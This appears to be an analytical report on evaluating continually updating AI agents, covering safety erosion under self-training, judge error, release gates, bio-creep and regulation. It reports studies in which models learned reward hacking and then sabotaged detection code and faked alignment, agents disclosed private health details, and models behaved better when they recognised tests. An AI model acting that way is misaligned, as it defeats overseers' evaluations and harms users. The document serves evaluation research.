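A checkpoint can look safer because it has become less capable. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models with TTRL, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 1B on a mix of mathematics problems and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The success rate of held-out attacks fell from 6% to 1%, which an evaluator measuring only safety would have recorded as an improvement. But the model's accuracy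 in mathematics ended at 1.2%, compared with 6.2% before training and 10.8% after training on mathematics alone, and it often gave a stock reply that the answer was 0.

An update can also make an agent more dangerous without changing its refusal rate. If an agent complies with 5% of harmful requests both before and after an update that makes it a much better programmer, the programs it writes for attackers will work more often.

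Each checkpoint should therefore be one point on a plot, with capability on one axis and a safety score on the other. If a developer reports April's capability score alongside March's safety score, the two scores come from different models.

### One judge for all checkpoints

Another language model usually decides whether a response is harmful, and it makes mistakes. If r is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then

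$$\text{measured failure rate} = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 4% of safe responses. The measured rate is about 5%. If the developer switches to a judge that flags only 1% of safe responses, the measured rate drops to about 2%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared its safety judge with human labels on 70 sampled judgments and found two disagreements, a rate of about 3%. That is accurate enough when 44% of runs fail, as in the paper's main results, but if an agent fails only 1% of the time, the judge's errors could outnumber the real failures.

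An open-weight judge is easiest to keep fixed, because the evaluator can store its weights along with its prompt and settings. A company can change or withdraw a judge offered only as an online service. The agent's own latest checkpoint is a particularly bad choice of judge, since an update that makes it more permissive as an agent could also make it more lenient as a judge. If a better judge becomes available, the evaluator can use it to regrade the stored responses of every earlier checkpoint.

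The cut-off for counting a response as safe can also hide changes. On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful instructions, Shao and colleagues' judge scored each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), and every response below 5 counted as safe. A model's typical response could therefore worsen from 1 to 4 without reducing the share counted as safe. Reporting how many responses got each score would reveal the change.

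### Refusals after harmless training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues, who created HEx-PHI, found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contained nothing harmful. In such fine-tuning, a person chooses the data and can add safety examples. There is much less opportunity to do this when an agent generates its own training tasks.

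Shao and colleagues tested four models that had trained themselves with Absolute Zero. In this method, the same model invents coding tasks and solves them, and the system checks its answers by running the code. The table gives percentages before and after this training. RedCode-Gen counts refusals to write malicious code, and the other tests count safe responses to harmful requests.

| Starting model | HarmBench (400 items) | HEx-PHI (300) | SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) | RedCode-Gen (160) |
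|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Some of these changes are small, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's drop of eight items on HEx-PHI, which could be chance. But all 14 scores fell, and SALAD-Bench is large enough to rule out chance in the choice of items. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell the most, perhaps because the training consisted of writing code on request. None of the four models was very safe to begin with, so the results are weak evidence about how a model with thorough safety training would change.

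Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models and repeated HarmBench every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, and monthly tests would catch such a decline, though late. Relying on a gradual decline is risky, however, because in the same study an agent that learned only through its memory stayed stable for about 50 rounds of customer service and then became unsafe by round 60, after a customer rewarded an unjustified refund with a high rating.

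The study's computer-use agent, SEAgent, had trained on tasks built around its recent failures. On RiOSWorld, a safety test for agents that operate a computer, the share of tasks with a completed unsafe action rose from 39.5% before training to 55.3% after it. A program checked for these actions, so a change in a judge's standards can't explain the rise. The unsafe rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving captchas. These categories are tiny, however. The phishing figures fit 2 of 11 tasks before training and 5 of 7 after it, so the two versions apparently had different numbers of scored tasks.

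A short round of safety training afterwards raised the smallest model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%. Shao and colleagues conclude that this doesn't fully restore the original 64.0%, but the remaining gap is five items out of 400. Measuring how much the training reverses the larger losses on malicious code would be a better test of the repair.

### Faster losses, and a way to prevent them

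In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three models for 500 steps, using either Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, a GRPO-based method for mathematics. Under both methods, the models' refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell from 96–99% to roughly 70–75%. With EVOL-RL, it fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama 3.2 1B. The rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps. After 5,000 steps, the Gemma model's rate had fallen to 61.2%.

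Their remedy tries to hold still the part of the model that produces refusals:

1. A tool called a transcoder splits the activity inside the model's layers into many features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. The researchers run 1,429 harmful prompts from three collections and estimate how much each feature contributes to a refusal. They keep the features that matter in all three collections, which are 1.2–1.8% of the total.
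3. They check these features by switching them off. In the Llama model, this lowered refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%. Rescaling an equal number of random features had no consistent effect.
4. During training, the system compares the chosen features' activity with their activity in the original model, and penalises any difference.

The training objective becomes

$$J(\theta) = R(\theta) - \lambda \sum_{k \in S} D\big(f_k(\theta_0),\, f_k(\theta)\big)$$

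where R is the ordinary training objective, S the set of refusal features, and D measures how far the activity of feature k has moved from its original pattern. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With the penalty, refusals stayed above 95% and capability was only slightly lower than without it. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 64.6% on the capability tests with the penalty and 64.7% without it, while the smaller Gemma model averaged 45.4% and 45.8% after 5,000 steps. Using a reward model to penalise unsafe answers during training, a more conventional remedy, prevented only part of the decline in refusals and also reduced the gain in capability.

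The larger drawback may be that the model refuses more harmless requests. Strong penalties sharply increased these refusals, and at the recommended strength Liu and colleagues report only that the rate was below 18%. An agent that turned down one harmless request in six would be hard to sell. The method also needs a transcoder for the model in question. The experiments measured only refusals of direct requests, so they don't show whether the penalty protects against planted instructions or unsafe tool use.

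The paper also has inconsistencies that make an independent replication important. It gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In its tuning experiment, the refusal rate reached only about 90% with λ at 0.5, so a value of 0.1 is very unlikely to have kept it above 95%. The paper also reports 69.85% as the final score without the penalty for both Qwen3-4B and the larger Gemma model.

### The mix of requests in the training stream

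Khattar and colleagues found that TTRL on mathematics alone did almost no damage to models' resistance to jailbreaks. Across five models and three sets of jailbreaks, the attacks' success rate changed by between −6 and +2 points in 14 of 15 cases, and in the remaining case it fell by 30 points. They then added 50 ordinary, harmless instructions to the training data. The table gives success rates in percent on one set of jailbreaks.

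| Model | Before | After mathematics only | After mathematics and harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 | 24 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 7 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–5 | 4 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The smallest increases could be noise, and the mixed runs lasted 350 steps instead of 250. But three of the models showed large increases. Khattar and colleagues think that TTRL rewarded the models for following instructions and so made them more compliant in general. The models were also less accurate in mathematics after the mixed runs than after training on mathematics alone. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 22.0% before training, 31.5% after training on mathematics alone and 16.9% after the mixed run.

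Adding jailbreaks to the training data had the opposite effect in 13 of 15 cases, making attacks less successful. The system takes the end of each response as its "answer", and refusals tend to end in the same few words, so they easily win the majority vote and training reinforces them. Harmful responses end in many different ways, so they seldom form a majority. But one set of jailbreaks already worked 82% of the time against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and training raised that rate to 94%.

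A safety result from a stream of mathematics problems therefore can't replace a test on live traffic, where users make many kinds of requests. The mix of requests also changes from week to week, so the same update rule may strengthen refusals one week and weaken them the next.

The results for Llama 3.2 1B seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues found that its refusals fell by 24 points after self-training on mathematics, while Khattar and colleagues found that it became slightly harder to jailbreak. The amount of training may explain part of this, since Liu and colleagues used 16,000 training items (500 steps with batches of 32) and Khattar and colleagues used 2,000 (250 steps with batches of 8). The measures also differ, because a confused answer to a harmful request counts as a lost refusal in the first study but not as a successful attack in the second. Scoring the same checkpoints both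 ways would show how much of the conflict comes from the measures.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Training can also damage behaviour that refusal tests don't cover. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where such tricks worked.

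The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious actors, pretend to be aligned, and sabotage work as a coding agent. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code 12% of the time. These other behaviours appeared at about the time it learned to cheat, though the researchers had not trained the model to do any of these things.

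Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but much of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested each checkpoint only with chat questions would have approved the model. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

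The researchers supplied the tricks and chose environments vulnerable to them, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But deployed agents do find exploits, as Cursor's Composer did with invalid tool calls. A sudden jump in reward is a good reason to run the full set of agent probes, even if no release is due.

### Did the update cause the failure?

Agents respond differently from run to run. If a new checkpoint leaks a customer's address in a test and the old one didn't, the update may have caused the leak, or the old checkpoint may also leak the address on some runs.

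Das and colleagues study this problem with pairs of agents in a simulated personal assistant's workspace. The agents rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools rather than their weights, but the method would suit weight updates too. Each of 48 sequences has five tasks in which one agent may rewrite itself, followed by five safety tests with rewriting switched off. The other agent, its frozen twin, takes the same safety tests. The researchers attribute a failure to the agent's changes if the twin stays safe and a judge model can trace the failure to a specific earlier change.

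In one case, an agent that had handled family travel wrote itself a rule to share personal details, including health information, whenever it coordinated family plans. Later, when it had to tell a friend that its user might be late for dinner, it also disclosed her medical appointment. The user had asked for "the complete context from my appointment details", so the rule wasn't the only pressure on the agent to disclose it.

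The agents that rewrote themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their twins failed none. Another model had reworded the tests to find cases in which only the agent that had rewritten itself would fail, so the twins' zero reflects how the tests were selected. Across all the versions it tried, the agents that rewrote themselves failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and their twins 833 times (24%). Even this difference is probably larger than it would be on ordinary tasks, because the tests were reworded to produce it.

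The same data show that a single pair is weak evidence that rewriting caused a failure. In 514 pairs, only the agent that had rewritten itself failed, but in 242 pairs only its twin did. If rewriting never prevented a failure, those 242 would be due to chance, and chance should account for about as many of the 514, or nearly half. Rewriting probably does prevent some failures, so the true share is probably lower, but it is unlikely to be negligible. The judge that traces causes helps identify which failures came from rewriting, though it may also find a plausible link where none exists.

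For an agent that updates its weights, an evaluator can narrow down the cause in four steps:

1. Run the failed probe many times on both checkpoints. If the new one fails 8 of 20 times and the old one fails once, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time.
2. Give the old weights the new agent's memory. If the failures continue, the notes are enough to cause them.
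3. Repeat the update from the old checkpoint with different random choices in training. If only one of five repeats fails the probe, the released checkpoint may have been unlucky.
4. Repeat it again with the suspect data replaced, and once more with shuffled rewards. If shuffled rewards weaken refusals just as much, the content of the feedback isn't the cause, and the developer should look at the size of the weight changes instead.

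Das and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs show only the effect of rewriting as a whole. To attribute the effect to one rule or tool, an evaluator would need an agent that lacks only that item. The evaluator can create that agent by deleting a file if the item is a note or tool, but weight updates require new training runs, as in the last two steps.

### What a test without failures can show

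If an agent fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A perfect score on the 300 items of HEx-PHI therefore still allows a failure rate of up to 1%. If the agent gets 100,000 such requests a month, it could comply with 1,000 of them. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. An attacker can also keep trying, and at 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63%.

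The limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Ten attempts at each of 30 prompts also make 300 trials, but they cover far fewer kinds of request. But one attempt per prompt can miss failures if the evaluator makes the model always choose its most probable next token, as Shao and colleagues did on most of their tests. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten under normal settings might never give it under this one. It is better to use the settings that users get and to test many prompts, with several attempts at each.

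Detecting a change takes even more trials. An evaluator needs about 2,400 trials on each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. A developer who releases several checkpoints a day may have to run a small set of trials on each one and a large set weekly.

### Failures that no probe covers

Fixed probes can find only the failures that someone thought of. An Anthropic model, for example, passed chat tests and then sabotaged code. But replacing the probes at every update would be worse, because scores from different updates would no longer be comparable.

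Evaluators can keep the fixed test set and also search for new failures, using tests written by people or another model. They have to search the old and new checkpoints equally hard, or the new one will seem less safe simply because someone looked harder. For a fair comparison, they can search each checkpoint separately and then run both on every test that exposed a failure. They can also add these tests to the fixed set. If the developer has kept the old checkpoints, evaluators can run the new tests on them to find which update introduced each problem.

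Monitoring live work can reveal other failures. Das and colleagues found that after their agents rewrote themselves, the share of reasoning records in which the agent kept an unsupported claim rose from 43.3% to 69.6%. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when agents had rewritten their tools, preventing only 54.8% of the harm, because a faulty tool can do damage even when the reasoning looks harmless.

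When failures are rare, most of such a monitor's flags would be false. Among 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, the same rates would produce about 71 correct flags and 960 false ones. People could still review the roughly 1,000 flagged outputs much faster than all 10,000.

### Agents that recognise a test

A more serious objection is that an agent may behave well because it notices that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better with transcripts of agents performing tasks than with chats. Newer models can probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

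*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested.

If an agent recognises tests equally well at every checkpoint, its safety scores will be too high, but evaluators can still detect a decline. A bigger problem arises when an update changes how often the agent recognises tests. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the probes that it mistakes for real work and none of those that it recognises as tests. In March it recognises 40% of the probes and fails 6% overall. In April it recognises 80% and fails 2%. The measured failure rate has dropped by two-thirds, although the agent's behaviour towards users has not changed.

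If probe sessions and their grades enter the training data of an agent that keeps training, its updates will reinforce whatever helps it score well, which could include recognising when it is being tested. Safety probes therefore need to be kept out of the training logs at least as strictly as any other test set.

An evaluator can measure how well an agent recognises tests by giving every checkpoint the same mixture of test and real transcripts and asking which are which. If the agent gets better at this while its safety scores improve, the safety improvement is suspect. Probes built from real sessions, with users' consent and private details replaced, are harder to recognise than invented ones. An agent may still hide its suspicion when asked, so it also helps to read its reasoning during the probes, though outsiders often can't. In Das and colleagues' study, the raw reasoning of Grok 4.3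 was encrypted, and GPT 5.6 Luna provided only summaries.

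## Approving a long series of updates

A release gate is the set of tests that an updated checkpoint must pass before it replaces the current one. Even if a gate works well for a single update, it can fail badly when a developer uses it for a hundred.

### The gate as a decision rule

To specify a gate, the developer chooses a reference checkpoint, the tests, the loss it will tolerate on each test, and what happens when an update fails. For test j, let dⱼ be the updated checkpoint's score minus the reference's, SEⱼ the standard error of that difference, and mⱼ the tolerated loss. A cautious gate approves the update only if

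$$d_j - 1.645\,\text{SE}_j > -m_j \quad \text{for every test } j$$

An update whose true loss equals the tolerance then passes that test about 5% of the time, and a worse update passes less often.

This rule approves an update only when tests show that it is harmless. Cursor instead releases Composer when its tests show no significant regression. The difference matters most with small test sets. Suppose two checkpoints get different results on 10% of the items. With 100 items, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points. A rule that blocks only statistically significant losses would let through a measured loss of 5 points, while the first rule, with a tolerance of one point, would require a measured gain of more than 4. To approve an update that is as good as the current checkpoint 80% of the time, the first rule needs about 6,200 items.

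When an update fails evaluation, the last approved checkpoint stays in service, but the developer has to decide where to resume training. If training continues from the rejected checkpoint, the next candidate starts with the same fault. If it restarts from the approved checkpoint, the agent loses what it has learned since then, unless the developer can repeat the training without the data that caused the fault.

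When an agent updates its weights between tasks, its developer has no time to run the full gate on each update. The developer can run the gate every night and keep an approved checkpoint to fall back on, but users would still be using an agent with up to a day's worth of unapproved updates.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose an agent scores 80%, and its gate allows each update to be up to one point worse than the previous checkpoint. If every update is half a point worse, twenty updates lower the score to 70%, even though each one passes the gate. Noise in the tests slows this decline but doesn't stop it. With 6,200 items, such an update would pass the cautious gate about a third of the time, so the agent's score would still fall if its developer kept proposing them.

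If the gate compares each update with the original checkpoint instead, the third update fails because the total loss has reached 1.5 points. But an agent that had improved from 80% to 90% could then fall to 79% and still pass. Comparing each update with the best checkpoint approved so far would limit the loss to one point. The evaluator should retest that checkpoint before using it as the baseline, as with any peak score.

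Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one, so a chain of such trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in diagnostic software that keeps changing after approval. They expected it to be worse there because software is easy to update. A manufacturer may also have reasons to propose a weaker model, such as lower running costs.

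Their simulated software classifies patients as having a condition or not. It has two scores: sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable compared with an earlier model if it loses no more than 5 points on either score and improves on at least one. The researchers compared six policies:

- Fixed never updates.
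- Blind approves everything.
- Baseline compares each update with the initial model.
- Reset compares it with the latest approved model.
- BAC compares it with every model approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- BABR does the same but relaxes the limit when the software has clearly improved.

In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In the second, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved for ten rounds at a time. In the third, the manufacturer retrained one kind of model on a growing set of data, so its proposals mostly got better. The table gives specificity in percent, averaged over 50 runs. Sensitivity followed the same pattern.

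| Policy | Steady decline, final model | Rise and fall, final model | Growing data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.7 | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| Blind | – | 71.2 | 92.8 |
| Baseline | 77.8 | 74.9 | 88.4 |
| Reset | 71.9 | 80.1 | 87.9 |
| BAC | 78.1 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| BABR | 78.2 | 79.9 | 85.8 |

In the first simulation, Reset lost about 7 points through roughly nine approved updates. In the second, it had the best result, while Baseline did badly because the initial model was so weak that almost any model could beat it. Only BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

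Feng and colleagues conclude that these two policies prevent bio-creep without giving up much improvement. That is fair compared with other policies that test their updates, since BAC averaged only 2 or 3 points less than Reset and Baseline on growing data. But it averaged 7 points less than Blind. All the policies that allowed updates ended with models that scored about 95–96%, so the difference came from waiting for proof before approving updates. If a developer's updates are nearly always good, that wait would delay improvements every week.

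The protection also depends on stable conditions. In another simulation, each proposed model was worse on average than the approved one but better at certain times. BAC approved models at those times and ended at 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for never updating. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), states that the earlier guarantees hold only if all the data are independent draws from one unchanging population, and presents approval policies for data that shift. A deployed agent's work shifts all the time, so the first two simulations probably overstate how well BAC would work for such an agent.

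### An error budget for many tests

The second problem with repeated testing is that every test can go wrong by chance. If twenty harmless updates each face one independent test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

With the cautious gate, a chance error instead approves an update whose true loss is at or above the tolerance. If twenty updates each have a true loss exactly at the tolerance, the gate has a 64% chance of approving at least one of them.

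Adding more tests to each update doesn't increase the cautious gate's risk of approving a harmful update, because the update still has to pass the test that measures the harm. But it makes harmless updates harder to approve. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of twenty independent tests, it has only a 1% chance of passing all twenty. Raising the chance of passing all twenty to 80% takes about 2.5 times as many items in every test.

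An error budget limits the risk over the whole series. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the chances on the separate tests, so a developer that wants a total risk of 5% over twenty updates can test each at 0.25%. When the series has no planned end, the shares have to shrink so that their sum stays within the budget. One way is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{k^2}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\alpha_k = \alpha$$

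where α is the total budget and αₖ the share for update k. With a budget of 5%, the first update gets 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%.

Eventually the remaining shares become so small that hardly any update can pass, which statisticians call alpha-death. Larger test sets postpone this. For the hundredth update to have the same chance of approval as under an ordinary 5% test, its test set would have to be nearly five times as large, or about 29,000 items in the earlier example. That may be affordable for automatic tests but not for tests that need human graders.

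BAC avoids alpha-death by limiting errors within a moving window. In the simulations, it allowed at most 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds, or about 1.3% per round if the developer spreads this error budget evenly. Each test uses part of the budget when it starts, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window.

The length of the window therefore has to suit the pace of updating. A manufacturer that released monthly updates would take more than a year to complete fifteen rounds. At Composer's fastest pace, fifteen rounds take about three days, and 0.2 bad approvals every three days could add up to 23 in a year.

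BABR also uses alpha-investing, which lets the developer earn more budget. When an approved model proves better than the previous benchmark, it becomes the new benchmark and the budget grows. Feng and colleagues considered increasing the budget after every approval, but a developer could exploit that by switching back and forth between two almost equal models.

Both policies can also test a candidate several times. If the data can't yet show that it is acceptable, it can wait for more data, for up to five rounds in the first simulations, and the tests share one error allowance. Waiting suits monthly updates better than updates every five hours, because Cursor may replace a Composer checkpoint before enough users' results have arrived to judge it.

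### Choosing updates with the same test set

These error rates depend on the assumption that each update is chosen independently of the items used to test it. Feng and colleagues ensure this by using only data collected after the manufacturer has proposed the model. A developer that reuses a fixed test set violates the assumption as soon as the results influence its next update, even if it never trains on the test items.

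Suppose a developer makes 100 equally good checkpoints, any two of which get different results on 10% of items, and keeps the one with the highest score on 1,000 items. On average, the winner's score will be about 1.8 percentage points too high. If the checkpoints always answer an item the same way, repeating the test won't help, because the error comes from which items happen to be in the set. The developer then trains the next 100 checkpoints from the winner and chooses again with the same items. Over many rounds, this selects for whatever raises the score on those 1,000 items.

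Organisers of machine-learning competitions have the same problem with teams that submit many models and adjust them to the published scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solved it by limiting what the scores reveal:

1. The organiser keeps the test items secret and chooses a step size, say one point.
2. A team submits a model, and the organiser scores it.
3. If the score beats the team's best published score by more than one step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
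4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best score again.

If sₜ is the score of submission t, Rₜ the published score and η the step size,

$$R_t = \begin{cases}\text{round}_\eta(s_t) & \text{if } s_t > R_{t-1} + \eta\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the published best is 70%, a model that scores 70.6% gets the same reply as one that scores 58%, while a model that scores 71.4% raises the published score to 71%. The team can't tell which small changes helped, so it can't add up hundreds of half-point gains that came from luck. With one-point steps, the published score can rise at most 100 times, however many models the team submits. This limit keeps the published score close to the true score of the team's best model, whatever strategy the team uses.

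The guarantee requires test items drawn independently from the population the model will work on, and the team must learn nothing about them except the published score. It also requires many items, and according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number needed for an error of ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts a participant holds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a test for a participant with one account needs about 8,000 items for an error of 5 percentage points and a million for an error of one point. These are worst-case figures, and Blum and Hardt report that the method also worked well on real submissions to a Kaggle competition and withstood practical attacks.

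If a vendor tunes separate adapters for 40 customers on one test set and carries lessons from one adapter to the next, it resembles a participant with 40 accounts and would need up to 40 times as many test items.

The Ladder is a good way to choose improvements but an incomplete release gate. An update that loses ten points gets the same reply as one that gains half a point, so the developer can't use the reply to check a tolerated loss. The reusable holdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), can report losses. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each result on data the developer can see with the same result on a sealed set. Applied to checkpoints, it would work like this:

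1. The developer divides its test items at random into a working set, whose results it may study freely, and a sealed set.
2. A program scores each candidate on both sets.
3. The program checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, say 3 points, after adding some random noise to the comparison.
4. If they don't, it reports the working-set score. The developer learns only that the sealed set roughly agrees.
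5. If they do, it reports the sealed-set score with a little noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the developer has to replace the sealed set.

A candidate that scores 74% on the working set and 73% on the sealed set would get a report of 74%. One that scores 80% on the working set and 72% on the sealed set would get a report of about 72%, and the developer would know that the candidate had overfitted the working set. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that makes an answer almost equally likely whether or not any particular item is in the data. This prevents any series of questions from revealing much about a single item.

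The developer uses up the budget mainly by overfitting. It can ask a great many questions as long as the two sets give similar answers, but each time the answers differ, some of the budget is used. The guarantee holds however the developer chooses the questions, but it again assumes that the sealed items are independent draws from one population and that the developer learns about them only through the program. If sealed items reach the agent's training logs, neither this method nor the Ladder offers any protection.

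A changing workload is harder to deal with, because a sealed test set from January can remain secret and still be unrepresentative of the requests that arrive in June. Another limit, which Feng and colleagues point out, is that methods that reuse old test data can't evaluate a model that needs inputs nobody recorded at the time. An agent that has learned to use a new tool, for example, needs test tasks in which the tool is available. Fresh items remain the better choice wherever the developer can afford them, and reuse allows more evaluations with items that are expensive to produce.

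### Plans approved in advance

Regulators face a similar choice between examining every new version of a product and examining the procedure that produces and tests those versions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only medical software that would not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed that manufacturers describe in advance which changes they intend to make and how they will keep the device safe and effective. Feng and colleagues set out to supply the details of this proposal, which has since become the predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA reviews such a plan as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

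The current version of the guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance allows automatic updates, and updates that differ between clinics, as long as the plan describes them.

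Such a plan could therefore cover a model that changes daily or separately for each customer, but only if the changes are narrow enough to test in advance, such as retraining the same network on more scans from the same type of scanner. Learning from whatever users ask the agent to do is too broad. An approved plan could still allow bio-creep if its protocol compared each version only with the one before it, which is the same weakness Reset has.

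The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

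Article 15(4) also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address such feedback loops with suitable safeguards. These loops can arise in any agent that trains on its own work. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits came from roughly this kind of loop, though an ordinary coding agent isn't usually a high-risk system.

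The definition in Article 3(23) has applied since February 2025. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 15 and 43. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

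A provider could update a high-risk system daily under these articles if it had planned the changes and could show that the system stayed within the provider's recorded limits. The articles don't specify how much loss is tolerated or which checkpoint to measure it against. They also don't specify whether 500 customers' adapters count as one system or 500. A provider would have the best case for treating them as one if its documentation set limits for every adapter and it tested each adapter against them.

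### What makes AI developers evaluate again

The largest AI developers also have their own rules for when a model needs a new risk assessment. These rules cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than the everyday quality that a release gate protects.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of a finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated AI research.

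This trigger suits a long series of updates because it compares each new model with the models already analysed, so a hundred small gains will eventually add up to a significant one. If the trigger used the previous release for comparison, every update might be too small to activate it. But "significantly" has no numerical threshold, and Anthropic itself decides when a model meets the description.

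Reporting every three to six months is slow for a model that changes daily. A product with Composer's fastest release pace would go through about 430 to 880 checkpoints between reports. But shorter intervals leave less time for careful evaluation. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because its staff needed the time to bring out the models' full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

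Events, more than dates, determine when OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, and incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. When OpenAI published a companion document on legal requirements in California and the EU in May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

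A trigger for unexpected gains works only if the developer notices them, so an automatic test that takes little compute has to run on every update. The trigger also covers only gains in capability. The GPT-4o update that flattered users did harm without any reported jump in dangerous capabilities, and an update that weakened a model's refusals might not trigger a new assessment either. OpenAI's promise to block releases over behaviour problems partly covers such cases, but it is part of the ordinary release process.

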